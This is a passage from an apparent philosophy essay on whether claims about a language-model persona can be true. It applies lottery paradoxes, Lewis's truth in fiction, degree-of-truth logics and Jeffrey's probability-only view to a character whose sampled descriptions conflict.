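Lissia starts with an example from the philosopher Vann McGee. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was more likely to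 win than Anderson.

Lissia argues that a slight variant of this example is a small lottery. Her friend Pasquale will order pizza with probability 0.4, pasta with probability 0.4, or roast beef with probability 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, she should believe of each dish that he won't order it, although he will order one of them. She can also believe that he will order pizza or pasta and that he won't order pizza, but not the conclusion that he will order pasta. We can avoid these results by giving up either the threshold or the closure of belief under classical logic, which includes conjunction closure.

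To decide between them, Lissia turns to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1894. Three barbers, Allen, Brown and Carr, never all leave their shop at once, and Allen never goes out without Brown. So if Carr is out, then if Allen is out, Brown is in. Suppose Carr is out. It seems to follow that if Allen is out, Brown is in, but we know that if Allen is out, Brown is out too. This seems to be the same failure as in McGee's example, without any probabilities. Lissia concludes that closure causes the problem in all these cases, including the lottery.

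This does not give the threshold account enough support. The problem in Carroll's puzzle comes from a nested conditional. The two premises are that Carr is out, and that if Carr is out, then if Allen is out, Brown is in. Anyone who accepts both premises will readily accept their conjunction. We could therefore restrict reasoning with nested conditionals and keep conjunction closure.

There is also a difficulty in moving from belief to truth. Lissia says she is not claiming that modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", can lead from truths to something untrue. To show that the threshold plays no part in Carroll's puzzle, she supposes instead that we should believe a claim if and only if it is true. But under that rule, the claims we should believe are exactly the true ones, so if modus ponens failed for belief, it would also fail for truth. The example then either counts against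 modus ponens for truth as well, which is more than Lissia claims, or leaves closure intact under that rule.

The threshold account makes modus ponens fail for truth. In *Cut-off points for the rational believer*, Lissia rewrites the lottery paradox as a sorites, the puzzle in which adding one grain at a time never seems to turn a few grains into a heap. We can do the same with Mira's home towns, using the sentence "If Mira is from neither of the first two towns, she is from none of the first three". Read "if" so that the sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is not. The sentence is then false only if she is from town 3, so it has a probability of 0.95 and is true. Its first part is also true, since it just passes the threshold, but its second part is unsettled, as we saw earlier.

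Lissia also argues that denying closure does not remove every problem. If it stops being rational to believe that the winner is outside a group of tickets once the group is large enough, then some particular ticket must make the difference. She would sooner reject modus ponens altogether than accept such a sharp boundary. For Mira, the boundary falls between the second town and the third. A defender of the threshold account has to accept that boundary because it follows from choosing a threshold of 0.9.

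### Watson's wound

Fiction is a better precedent than belief, because we often say that something is true in a story when it isn't true in reality. David Lewis's general view is that a claim is true in a story if it would have been true had someone told the story as known fact. This view needs adjusting for inconsistent stories. For example, Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson only one war wound but put it in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another.

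Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, breaks such a story into consistent fragments by leaving parts out, works out what is true in each fragment, and compares two ways of combining the results:

| Method | A claim is true in the story if it is true in | What we keep | What we lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | every fragment | Consistency and conjunction closure | Some of what the author explicitly wrote |
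| Union | at least one fragment | Everything the author explicitly wrote, in normal cases | Consistency and conjunction closure |

Lewis first proposed the method of intersection, but by 1983 he thought its drawbacks were too great. Under the method of union, it is true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both places. Lewis thinks this is the right result, and that if everything that follows from a contradictory story counted as true in it, every claim would be true in it.

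If we treat each description of Mira as a fragment, intersection makes a claim true only if every description supports it, which is a threshold of 1, and union makes it true if at least one does. The threshold account lies between the two. Lewis shows that we can give up conjunction closure without ending up with nonsense.

But the threshold account rejects far more conjunctions than Lewis's method of union does, including some that are true in most versions of a story. With union, a conjunction is true if all its parts are true together in at least one fragment, or consistent version of the story. "Mira is patient, generous and fond of dogs" would qualify, since the three independent traits occur together in about 86% of her descriptions. So would "Mira is from none of the first 19 towns", because some descriptions put her in town 20.

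Lewis also had a reason for accepting contradictory truths that doesn't apply to Mira. Conan Doyle wrote both things about Watson's wound, and Lewis wanted to respect what he wrote. No description of Mira rules out all 20 towns. We get that contradiction only by counting across descriptions that are each consistent.

Lewis warns that the method of union can lead readers to believe in a possibility that doesn't exist, because things that are each true in a story may be impossible together. A list of truths about Mira could mislead a user in the same way, by suggesting a character the model has never described.

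### Truth in fiction as a kind of belief

Currie (1986), in *Fictional Truth*, objects that Lewis introduced the method of union only to deal with inconsistent stories, and that it handles obvious slips badly. If Conan Doyle had put Watson's wound in the leg every time but one, when he put it in the shoulder, we would say that it was in his leg and ignore the exception. The method of union would also make it true that the wound was in his shoulder. A threshold of 0.9 gives the result Currie wants if the exception is rare enough.

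Currie holds that "truth in fiction is more like belief than truth". His account relies on an imagined reader who takes the novel for an honest report and knows what people in the author's community commonly believed. A claim is true in the novel if this reader could reasonably infer that the author believed it. When the narrator is unreliable, the reader must consider the beliefs of an unseen teller behind the narrator.

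This explains several features of fiction. An author can believe that Holmes has some number of teeth without believing that he has any particular number, so the story can leave the number open. People can also hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything that follows from them. If truth about Mira is a matter of what some imagined author believes, the arguments of Kyburg and Foley might apply to it after all.

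However, Currie's reader is trying to work out what one person believes. An author who calls Mira patient on one page and generous on the next presumably believes that she is both. People seldom fail to combine two things they have just written, even though they often miss more remote consequences of their beliefs.

Currie's definition can also produce a lottery case. Suppose Conan Doyle had mentioned the wound 20 times and put it in a different place each time. A reader who assumed he had one of these places in mind, and had no reason to favour any of them, would be 95% sure he did not believe it was in the left calf. If 95% were enough for a reasonable inference, it would be true in the stories that the wound was not in the left calf, and likewise for the other 19 places.

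That seems wrong, and what Currie says about a simpler case suggests he would agree. If the text gives no reason to prefer the leg to the shoulder, he says, it is true only that the wound is in one or the other. Similarly, the natural verdict on Mira's home town is that she is from one of the 20 towns, but it is not settled which. Currie's definition gives this verdict only if high probability is not enough for reasonable inference.

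### Does "true" only mean "probable"?

The main objection to a threshold account without conjunction closure is that it is no longer about truth. We normally move freely between "Mira is patient" and "It is true that Mira is patient". If we can do this, conjunction closure follows:

1. It is true that Mira is patient, and it is true that she is generous.
2. So Mira is patient, and she is generous.
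3. So Mira is patient and generous.
4. So it is true that Mira is patient and generous.

If we replace "true" with "probable", the argument fails at the second step, because it may be probable that Mira is patient even if she isn't. The threshold account has to block the argument too, according to the objection, because "true" in that account just means "at least 90% probable".

A defender can reply that "true of the persona" always meant true according to a body of text, as in fiction, rather than plainly true. Currie says that when we repeat a sentence from Jane Austen's *Emma*, what we say is true only if it is short for "It is part of the story of *Emma* that ...". The second step fails for fiction as well. It is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, but we can't conclude that anyone of that name lived there. So a failure at that step doesn't show that "true"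 means "probable".

This reply is good but incomplete. For a single consistent novel, we can keep "in the story" in front of every line, and the argument works. If Emma is clever in the story and rich in the story, she is clever and rich in the story. The argument can fail for Mira, because a claim about her has to hold in at least 90% of a collection of texts, and two claims can each meet that threshold when their conjunction doesn't. Similarly, most voters may want lower taxes, and most may want better schools, without most voters wanting both.

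The defender should therefore say that "true of Mira" means "true in nearly every version of Mira". This definition is clear, and it differs from saying that a lottery ticket will "probably" lose, because nobody is guessing at a hidden fact. But it describes the collection of versions, just as the claims about taxes and schools describe the electorate. Nothing guarantees that any one version of Mira fits all the claims that hold in nearly every version.

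### Combining what is true

A user loses nothing by giving up conjunction closure when one of the claims holds in every description. Suppose the developer has written that Mira is a nurse, and the model never departs from this. "Mira is a nurse and is patient" is then exactly as probable as "Mira is patient". The user can combine any number of such facts with one claim that passes the threshold, and the conjunction will pass too.

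Problems can start when the user adds a second claim of that kind. In the earlier cello example, it was true that Mira plays the cello or the viola and that she does not play the viola, but it was unsettled whether she plays the cello. A user who writes a story in which she takes her cello to a rehearsal goes beyond what is true of her, although each step seemed safe.

If a user learns from the account only that each of two claims is true, they can't tell whether it is safe to combine them. For that, they need the probabilities, or a count of how often the claims hold together.

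The effect could be larger if a developer collects the truths about Mira and adds them to the prompt as her official description. When her 45 traits were independent, only about one description in ten gave her all of them, and she usually lacked a virtue or two. With the whole list in the prompt, the model would tend to give her every trait every time.

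## Should truth about a persona come in degrees?

A threshold makes a claim with probability 0.95 true and leaves a claim with probability 0.85 unsettled. We could instead drop the threshold and treat the probabilities as degrees of truth. A claim that holds in 95% of Mira's descriptions would then be true to degree 0.95, and only a claim that holds in all of them would be completely true.

If truth comes in degrees, the contradiction about Mira's home town disappears, because we no longer have to accept 21 incompatible claims outright. Each claim "Mira is not from town i" is true to degree 0.95, "Mira is from one of the 20 towns" is true to degree 1, and "Mira is from none of them" is true to degree 0. A defender of the threshold account also had to accept a sharp boundary between ruling out two towns and ruling out three. With degrees, there is no such boundary, since the degree falls by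 0.05 with each additional town we rule out, from 0.95 for one town to 0 for all 20.

A degree of truth is different from a degree of confidence. If we are 99% confident that a lottery ticket will lose, we are unsure whether it will win or lose, but it will do one or the other. In contrast, we could know everything about how the model describes Mira and still call a claim about her 0.95 true.

### Cool, warm and borderline tall

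Philosophers developed degrees of truth mainly to deal with vague words. In *General Semantics* (1970), Lewis considers "cool" and "warm", which have no exact boundary between them. We could draw the boundary at many temperatures, and a lukewarm object counts as cool on some of these choices and warm on others. Lewis suggests that the degree of truth of "this is cool" is the measure of the set of boundaries that make it true, where the set of all boundaries has measure 1.

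Suppose "this is cool" and "this is warm" are both true to degree 0.5. "This is cool or cool" is then also true to degree 0.5, but "this is cool or warm" is true to degree 1, because it holds wherever we draw the boundary between cool and warm. So how true a compound sentence is depends on more than how true its parts are.

Hans Kamp developed a similar idea in *Two theories about adjectives* (1975). As Kennedy (2006) explains in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, Kamp starts with a description of the world that leaves borderline cases open, then considers the ways to complete it. A sentence's degree of truth is the probability of the completions in which it is true. If we treat the developer's few lines about Mira as the incomplete description and the model's samples as the completions, we get the proposal for personas.

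Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, calls her version of these degrees "verities", or degrees of closeness to clear truth, and also treats them as probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) object that she doesn't explain what verities derive from or why they should be probabilities. They try to supply both explanations by deriving verities from how our concepts relate to one another. The explanation is simpler for Mira, because her degrees of truth come from counting descriptions, and shares of consistent descriptions obey the laws of probability.

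### Two readings of the same number

*Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025) gives the general form of such theories. Each way of filling in what is unsettled makes every sentence either true or false, by the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each way also has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a sentence A, v(A), is the total weight of the ways that make A true. If the ways of filling in Mira's details are her possible descriptions, v(A) is the description probability of A.

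Iacona and Iaquinto offer two readings of a sentence's value. It can be a verity, which measures how adequately the sentence represents reality, or a credibility, which measures how rational it would be to accept the sentence. A sentence can be highly credible but completely false.

The two hosts in Bulls-and-Cows show the difference between credibility and verity. The first keeps one secret number, while the second picks a new one before each answer. At the start of either game, "The number is not 73685" has a credibility of about 0.99996 for the player. With the first host, the claim has a verity of 0 if the secret number is 73685 and 1 otherwise. The second host has no fixed number, so a defender of degrees can say that the verity is also 0.99996. Mira is like the second host unless a developer has stored her home town somewhere.

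Iacona and Iaquinto don't try to settle whether truth has degrees. They think the strongest case for their theory comes from credibility, which is useful whatever we think about truth. For example, one view is that "the coin will land heads" is already true or false, depending on what will actually happen. Another is that it is true in some possible futures and false in others, and nothing makes it simply true or false. On both views, we can give it a credibility of 0.5.

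### Three rules for "and"

Some people who believe in degrees of truth don't treat them as probabilities. Under the usual rules of fuzzy logic, which Weatherson sets out in *True, Truer, Truest*, the degree of truth of a compound claim depends only on the degrees of its parts. A conjunction is as true as its least true part, a disjunction is as true as its truest part, and the degree of a denial is 1 minus the degree of the claim it denies.

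A second fuzzy rule for "and" comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's treatment of "if". Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, gives the rule for "if": "if P then Q" is completely true when Q is at least as true as P, and otherwise falls short of 1 by the difference between them. We can then define a stronger "and" by reading "P and Q" as the denial of "if P then not Q". Its degree is

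$$v(P \text{ and } Q) = \max\big(0,\; v(P) + v(Q) - 1\big)$$

The matching rule for "or" adds the degrees of the parts, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the three sets of rules to Mira.

| Claim about Mira | Probabilistic rules | Minimum and maximum | Łukasiewicz's strong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is from none of the 20 towns. | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| She is from one of the 20 towns. | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
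| She is patient and patient. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| She has all 45 traits, which are independent. | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| She has all 45 traits, which always fail together. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The minimum and maximum rules give badly wrong results in the first two rows. In every description, Mira is from one of the 20 towns, yet the maximum rule makes "she is from one of them" true only to degree 0.05, because each of its parts is true only to that degree.

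The strong rules get these two rows right but make "patient and patient" less true than "patient". Each added "patient" lowers the degree of truth by 0.05, so a sentence that calls her patient 20 times is true to degree 0, although it holds in 95% of her descriptions.

The two fuzzy rules for "and" match the upper and lower limits on the probability of a conjunction. The minimum rule gives the upper limit, reached when the parts are false together as often as possible, and the strong rule gives the lower limit, reached when they are false together as rarely as possible. Neither rule depends on how often the parts are actually false together.

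No other rule based only on the degrees of the parts could get all the rows right. The 20 denials about Mira's home town are each true to degree 0.95, and so is each of the 20 repetitions of "Mira is patient". Such a rule must give both conjunctions the same value, but the first should get 0 and the second 0.95. Kamp made this point with a half-true sentence, and Linglib's *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* states it as a formal theorem. If "Odile drinks tea" is true to degree 0.5, so is its denial. "She drinks tea and she drinks tea" should be half true, and "she drinks tea and she doesn't" should be completely false, but the rule's inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

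### What the minimum rule preserves

The minimum rule is attractive here because it makes conjunction closure hold at any threshold. A conjunction is exactly as true as the least true claim in it, so if every claim in a set is true to at least degree t, their conjunction is too. Someone who still wanted a line between true and untrue could put it at 0.9, and any conjunction of Mira's truths would also be true.

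The truths would also be consistent with each other in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". We can imagine a character who has every simple property that is more than half true of Mira and lacks all the others. Under the minimum and maximum rules, any compound claim that is more than half true of Mira is fully true of this character. All the claims that pass a threshold above one half are therefore true of this character together.

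Under the minimum rule, Mira is not from any of the 20 towns, because no claim that she is from a particular town is more than half true. She also has all 45 traits, even if they are independent and only about one description in ten includes them all. The rule avoids the lottery paradox, but the model may never have written the character that results.

The rule also changes the cello example. "Mira plays the cello or the viola" holds in 93% of her descriptions, but the maximum rule gives it the higher of its two parts' degrees, which is 0.85. It no longer passes the threshold, so we can't use it to draw the conclusion that failed. This lets us keep the argument, but we have to give up a premise that nearly every description supports.

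It is also hard to decide which claims are simple. Suppose towns 1 to 10 are all in Brittany and the other ten are elsewhere. "Mira is from Brittany" holds in half the descriptions, so if we count it as a simple claim, it is true to degree 0.5. If we instead list the ten towns and join them with "or", the degree drops to 0.05. How true it is that Mira comes from Brittany shouldn't depend on whether we have a word for the region.

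### Good arguments with untrue conclusions

Probabilistic degrees of truth give the right values for compound claims, but they do not preserve conjunction closure at a threshold, because two claims can each meet the threshold while their conjunction falls below it. Defenders of probabilistic degrees have to explain how we can still reason with claims that are nearly true.

We could call an argument valid if its conclusion must be completely true whenever its premises are. But then an argument's validity wouldn't help us reason from claims about Mira's traits, because none of those claims is completely true. We could instead require the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. But with Łukasiewicz's "if", the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" is invalid by this standard. When P is true to degree 0.5 and Q to degree 0.2, "if P then Q" is true to degree 0.7, so the conclusion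 is less true than either premise. Dorr mentions a third option, that a valid argument whose premises are all above some threshold of truth should never have a conclusion below it, and objects that we couldn't chain such arguments.

Edgington's standard uses shortfalls. An argument is valid if its conclusion can never fall short of complete truth by more than its premises do in total:

$$1 - v(C) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - v(A_i)\big)$$

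Adams and Levine had used this limit for uncertain premises, and Edgington applies it to premises that are less than clearly true. Iacona and Iaquinto prove that an argument without special vocabulary meets Edgington's standard exactly when it is valid in classical logic. One half of the proof shows that a classically invalid argument fails the standard. If an argument is classically invalid, there could be a description in which its premises hold and its conclusion doesn't. If that description has all the weight, the premises have no shortfall and the conclusion has a shortfall of 1, so the argument fails.

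By this standard, the step from the 20 denials to "Mira is from none of the 20 towns" is valid. The premises' shortfalls add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, which allows a completely false conclusion. Dorr calls this conception of validity "wild", but it gives useful guidance when an argument has few premises. In the cello example, the premises have shortfalls of 0.07 and 0.08, so the conclusion must be true to at least degree 0.85, which is exactly its degree.

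To work out how true a conjunction is, Edgington uses conditional verity, the degree a claim would have if we decided to count another claim as definitely true. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity of B given A. Mira is not from town 1 in 19 of 20 cases. If we count that as settled, 19 towns remain, and she is not from town 2 in 18 of 19 cases. Continuing through all the towns gives

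$$\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{18}{19} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0}{1} = 0$$

The first few factors are close to 1, so adding another denial seems harmless. By the end, only town 20 is left, so the claim that she is not from there has a conditional verity of 0.

### When we talk about the degrees themselves

Classical logic works less well once sentences mention degrees. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, adds expressions such as "it is determinate to degree 0.5 that". A sentence's degree is the share of ways of making things precise that make it true. He asks which arguments should constrain the beliefs of someone whose confidence in each claim matches its degree.

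Suppose half of Odile's descriptions have her drinking tea, and consider this sentence:

*Odile drinks tea, and it is true to degree 0.5 that she does.*

The second part is about the whole collection of descriptions, so it holds in all of them or in none. The sentence is therefore true to degree 0.5 if exactly half the descriptions include tea, and otherwise to degree 0. It entails that Odile drinks tea, since that is its first part. By Williams's standard it also entails that she doesn't, because "she doesn't drink tea" is true to degree 0.5 whenever the sentence is, and so is never less true than the sentence. But the sentence does not entail that she both does and doesn't drink tea, because that is always true to degree 0.

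So two conclusions can each follow from a premise even when their conjunction doesn't. Another rule that fails is Cut, which lets us use what we have already inferred as an extra premise without changing what follows. The sentence entails "Odile drinks tea", but if we add that as a second premise, the two together become inconsistent by Williams's standard.

Williams replies that this does little harm to ordinary reasoning. The step from two premises, "A" and "B", to "A and B" remains valid by his standard, and so does every classical argument that doesn't mention degrees. Problems arise only when someone mixes claims about a persona with claims about how true those claims are. Developers might do this in a test report, but it would be an unusual way to talk to Odile.

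### Does the lottery tell us anything about truth?

Edgington supports her theory by comparing the lottery and preface paradoxes with the sorites, the puzzle about heaps. In each case, many premises that seem almost certain together lead to an absurd conclusion. If probabilities explain what goes wrong with beliefs about a lottery, perhaps they also explain what goes wrong in reasoning with words like "tall" and "heap".

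Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, argues that the comparison gives Edgington's theory no support, and that some of the differences between the puzzles count against theories like it. She considers a line of men that starts with one who is seven feet tall. Each man after him is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the one before. It seems that if any one of them is tall, the next must be too, but after about 4,000 steps we reach a man less than four feet tall. Edgington can say that each step is nearly true and that the small shortfalls add up.

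But we can also state the argument with two premises: the first man is tall, and anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter than a tall man is also tall. The second premise is just as convincing as the individual steps, yet Edgington's theory gives it a verity of 0. So a sentence about vague matters can seem true without being nearly true. We can't shorten the preface paradox as convincingly, because a modest author isn't inclined to believe that everything in the book is right.

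Keefe's other main objection is that our inclination to believe a complex sentence about tallness is a poor guide to its verity. We can usually tell how confident we are of a claim, however complicated, and use that to decide how far to trust a conclusion. But we would have to work out the verity from the theory, and then we might as well follow a theory without degrees, such as the one Keefe defends, on which a vague sentence is true if it is true however we make it precise.

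Neither objection easily applies to Mira. The short version of her paradox would need the premise that, whichever of the 20 towns we name, she isn't from it, which nobody who knows how the model describes her would find convincing. As for knowing the degrees, we can find the degree of a complex claim by counting the descriptions in which it holds, without relying on our inclination to believe it.

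Her towns also do not form the gradual series of cases that a sorites needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, neighbouring cases in the series must differ so little that a vague word that applies to one seems to apply equally to the next.

This protects the proposal from Keefe's objections, but it also means that vagueness no longer supports the proposal. If Mira's case is much more like a lottery than like a line of men, the fact that probabilities handle it well may not be evidence about truth. Keefe says we don't need degrees of truth to explain something that uncertainty alone would explain. The usual kind of uncertainty can't explain Mira's case, because there doesn't have to be a fact about her home town for us to be uncertain of. But we can explain the paradox without partial truth, by saying that each denial holds in 95% of the descriptions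 and that no description contains them all.

### Partly true, or probably true?

Nicholas Smith believes that truth has degrees but denies that probabilities can measure them. (He is not the Smith who extended the lottery theorem to infinitely many possibilities.) He argues that, for certain connectives and in at least some circumstances, any adequate account of truth must let the truth of a compound sentence depend only on the truth of its parts. Theories that count the ways of making a sentence precise don't do this. In his view, they may measure the probability that a sentence is true, or how far we may assert it, but not how true it is.

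Defenders of probabilistic degrees can reply that the ordinary rules hold within each description. If Mira is patient and generous in a description, then she is patient in it and she is generous in it. The rules fail only for the totals across descriptions, and the example of Mira's home towns shows that totals calculated from the parts alone would be wrong. Iacona and Iaquinto say that degrees of truth need not obey such rules.

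This is a good reply to the complaint about "and", but 0.95 can still naturally be read as a probability of truth. If we sample one more description of Mira, there is a 95% chance that "she is not from town 1" will be true in it. Similarly, before a fair coin is tossed, "the coin will land heads" has a probability of 0.5. On Iacona and Iaquinto's first reading, we can call that sentence half true, but it is hard to see what this adds.

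Vague words give us some idea of what partial truth would be. Williams (2011) explains in the book review *Nicholas JJ Smith* that, on Smith's account, a word like "bald" is vague because people with almost the same hair are almost equally good cases of baldness. "He is bald" therefore gets gradually truer as a man loses his hair. "Mira is from town 1" doesn't get gradually truer, because in each description she is either from there or not.

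The two kinds of degree can also give the same number for very different characters. Suppose Odile is 1.75 metres tall in every description, which makes her a borderline case of "tall". Mira is 1.95 metres tall in half of her descriptions and 1.55 in the other half. If we count both the descriptions and the ways of making "tall" precise, "Odile is tall" and "Mira is tall" could both be true to degree 0.5. Odile's degree comes from the vagueness of "tall", while Mira's comes from conflict between her descriptions, each of which makes her either clearly tall or clearly not tall.

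A truer claim doesn't always mean that the character has more of the quality. If Odile is moderately patient in every description, and Mira is extremely patient in 95% of hers and irritable in the rest, then "Odile is patient" is truer than "Mira is patient", although Mira is usually the more patient of the two. Timothy Williamson used similar cases against Lewis and Kamp, who thought we could explain "David is braver than Saul" as meaning that "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave". Iacona and Iaquinto answer that we should give up that explanation of "braver" and keep the degrees. That saves the theory, but the degree of truth then doesn't measure how patient Mira is.

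In *Probabilist Antirealism*, Douven, Horsten and Romeijn (2010) try to reduce truth in the language of empirical science to degrees of belief. If such a reduction worked, Smith's contrast between truth and its probability would be much weaker. The reduction still wouldn't directly justify the proposal about Mira, because a share of descriptions is not a degree of anyone's belief.

Edgington says that verities are not new truth-values. Jones disagrees in *Verities and truth-values*, arguing that the idea of truth has two uses, one in semantics, the theory of what sentences mean, and one that is merely expressive, as when we say "that's true" to agree with someone. On Jones's view, Edgington's arguments may show that verities can't serve the expressive use, but they don't rule out verities being truth-values in the semantic sense. Jones also rejects her suggestion that verities and the classical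 values, true and false, can describe the same thing without competing.

This gives a defender of degrees for personas a better reply to Smith. The number 0.95 could belong to the semantics of "Mira is patient", even though people who say "it's true that Mira is patient" only mean that she is patient. But the numbers for "Mira is patient" and "Mira is generous" don't determine the value of "Mira is patient and generous", which depends on which descriptions make her patient and which make her generous. A semantic theory could assign each claim the set of descriptions in which it holds, and then calculate the degrees from those sets. The sets would then give each claim its meaning, and the degrees would only summarize them.

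### What should a biographer write?

Even if truth about Mira has degrees, a biographer still has to decide which sentences to include. Dorr asks how beliefs about a sentence's degree of truth should bear on whether to assert it. Iacona and Iaquinto answer that a sentence is assertible to the extent that it is credible. This lets us compare sentences, but a biographer must either include a sentence or leave it out.

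If truth comes in degrees, the lottery paradox becomes a problem about what to assert instead of what is true. The obvious rule is to assert whatever is true to at least degree 0.9. For Mira's home town, this rule produces the same impossible biography as the threshold account did, because each sentence is true to at least degree 0.9 but all of them together are true to degree 0.

The lottery paradox is easier to deal with in a biography. We can judge the biography as a whole and require the conjunction of its sentences to be true to at least degree 0.9. The biographer may then deny any two of the towns, but not three. Which two they deny is arbitrary, and this would be a serious objection if their choice settled what was true of Mira. It is harmless in a biography because writers always choose which truths to mention.

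If Mira's 45 traits are independent, however, the rule allows the biographer to mention only two of them. Otherwise the biographer must use looser statements, such as "she has at least 41 of these traits". The rule also doesn't specify what counts as one biography. If two writers follow it separately, someone who reads both books could find four denials whose combined degree is only 0.80.

Unlike her biographer, Mira helps to settle what is true of her by answering questions. Suppose a user asks her about the towns one at a time, and she may deny a town only if the denial is true to at least degree 0.9 given the conversation so far. Her first denial is true to degree 0.95, and her second to degree 18/19, or about 0.947, because 19 towns remain. The eleventh is true to degree 0.9 exactly. The twelfth would be true only to degree 8/9, or about 0.889, so she has to stop with nine towns still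 possible.

This procedure can't lead to a contradiction, provided that each answer takes the earlier ones into account. Each permitted denial leaves at least 90% of the remaining weight, so some description always fits the whole conversation. At the start, the conjunction of all 11 denials was true only to degree 0.45. This doesn't count against Mira's answers, because each denial settles more about where she is from. If a biographer had made the same 11 statements about her before the conversation, they would together have been more false than true.

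The biographer could avoid choosing a cut-off by stating the degrees, as in "It is true to degree 0.95 that Mira is not from town 1." Each such statement is completely true, so the biographer can combine any number of them. But "Mira is not from town 1 in 95% of the model's descriptions" would give the reader the same information without mentioning truth.

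## Could there be only probabilities, and no truths about the persona?

A biographer who can report that 95% of the model's descriptions put Mira somewhere other than town 1 may not need to ask whether it is also true that she isn't from town 1. On what we can call the probability-only view, each claim about a persona has a probability, and there is no further fact about whether the claim is true.

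The probability-only view differs from the view that truth about a persona comes in degrees, on which "Mira is patient" is true to degree 0.95. On the probability-only view, the claim isn't true to any degree, and 0.95 is how strongly we should expect the next description to make her patient. There are truths about each description and about the model that produces them, but no further truths about Mira.

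### One vaccine, two patients

The view has a precedent in the philosophy of science. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but only assign them probabilities. He was answering Richard Rudner, who had pointed out that no scientific hypothesis is completely certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that it is probable enough, and Rudner thought the probability required depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

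Jeffrey replied that if the threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, no single threshold can be right. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be probable enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, either the vet or the doctor gets bad advice. The scientist can serve both by giving them the probability and letting each decide.

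The same reasoning applies to Mira's fondness for dogs, which has a probability p of 0.95. Suppose that acting on the claim brings a gain b if it holds in the version of Mira we meet, and a loss c if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

A user who mentions dogs to start a conversation has about as much to gain as to lose, so any probability above one half is enough. A publisher planning a picture book about Mira and her dog might lose 30 times as much if she turned out to dislike dogs as it would gain if she liked them. It needs a probability above 30/31, or about 0.97, so it should wait. Neither has to settle whether Mira really likes dogs. On this view, the threshold account mistakenly treats a threshold for making a decision as a threshold for what is true of the character.

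### Consistency without flat beliefs

If there are no truths about Mira, we need another way to say what is wrong with contradictory claims about her. David Christensen offers one in *Putting logic in its place* (2004), arguing that logic limits how confident we may be rather than which beliefs we may hold outright. Talbott's 2005 review of the book, also titled *Putting Logic in its Place*, explains that the laws of probability serve the purpose people usually expect consistency to serve. They give "p or not p" a probability of 1 and "p and not p" a probability of 0, and they make anything that follows from p at least as probable as p. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* suggests that being more confident of p than of "p or q" is much the same failure of logic as believing p and disbelieving "p or q".

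Christensen's main example develops the preface paradox. A historian believes every statement in his new book but also thinks that every earlier book in his field contained errors and that he is less careful than his rivals. A society then offers a large cash prize for any book in which nobody finds an error within a year. If his beliefs had to include everything that follows from them, he would have to believe that he was about to win. He might turn down a good deal on a used car because he would soon be able to afford a better one. Christensen concludes that rational beliefs don't have to meet this standard, although degrees of confidence must satisfy the laws of probability.

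Christensen still allows for flat belief, which is either on or off. According to Lance's *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, Jeffrey comes close to claiming that flat belief doesn't exist, or that it doesn't matter to epistemology, decision theory or ethics. The probability-only view follows Jeffrey in dropping flat truths about personas, and Christensen in using the laws of probability to keep our expectations consistent.

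### Mira's next description

Suppose we are about to sample one more description of Mira. Each denial about her home town has a probability of 0.95, and the conjunction of all 20 has a probability of 0. The lottery paradox arises only if we move from "probable" to "true", and on the probability-only view we never do. Conjunction closure is a principle about truths, so it doesn't apply here.

The view can also explain why it was tempting to call each denial true. In Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, we find a rule he credits to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The number of truths we should expect in a list of claims is the sum of their probabilities:

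$$E[\text{number of truths}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i)$$

For the 20 denials the sum is 19, and exactly 19 of them are true under every description of Mira. For her 45 traits the sum is 42.75, whether or not the traits are independent. Someone who asserts the whole list can expect to be right about nearly everything on it, while knowing that it probably contains at least one error.

We can also put the paradox in terms of money. Imagine 20 bets, one for each town, each paying £1 if the next description does not put Mira in that town. Someone who treated all 20 denials as settled would be willing to pay £1 for each bet, or £20 in total, and would get back £19 whichever town came up. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Someone who followed the probabilities would pay at most 95p for each bet and at worst break even. As Talbott explains, Christensen thinks a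 Dutch book reveals a defect in a person's degrees of confidence even if there are no bookmakers around.

### Whose probabilities are they?

The simplest answer is that the probabilities are an observer's forecasts. Someone who knows what share of the model's descriptions present Mira as patient, and knows nothing specific about the next one, can use that share as the probability that the next one will too.

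Most observers have to learn the share. Jeffrey discusses someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and at first treats every possible bias as equally likely. This person gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, and 2/3 on the second if the first lands heads. By the same method, an observer who has seen 20 descriptions, 18 of which made Mira patient, should give a probability of 19/22, or about 0.86, that the next one will make her patient. That forecast is reasonable even if the true share is 0.95.

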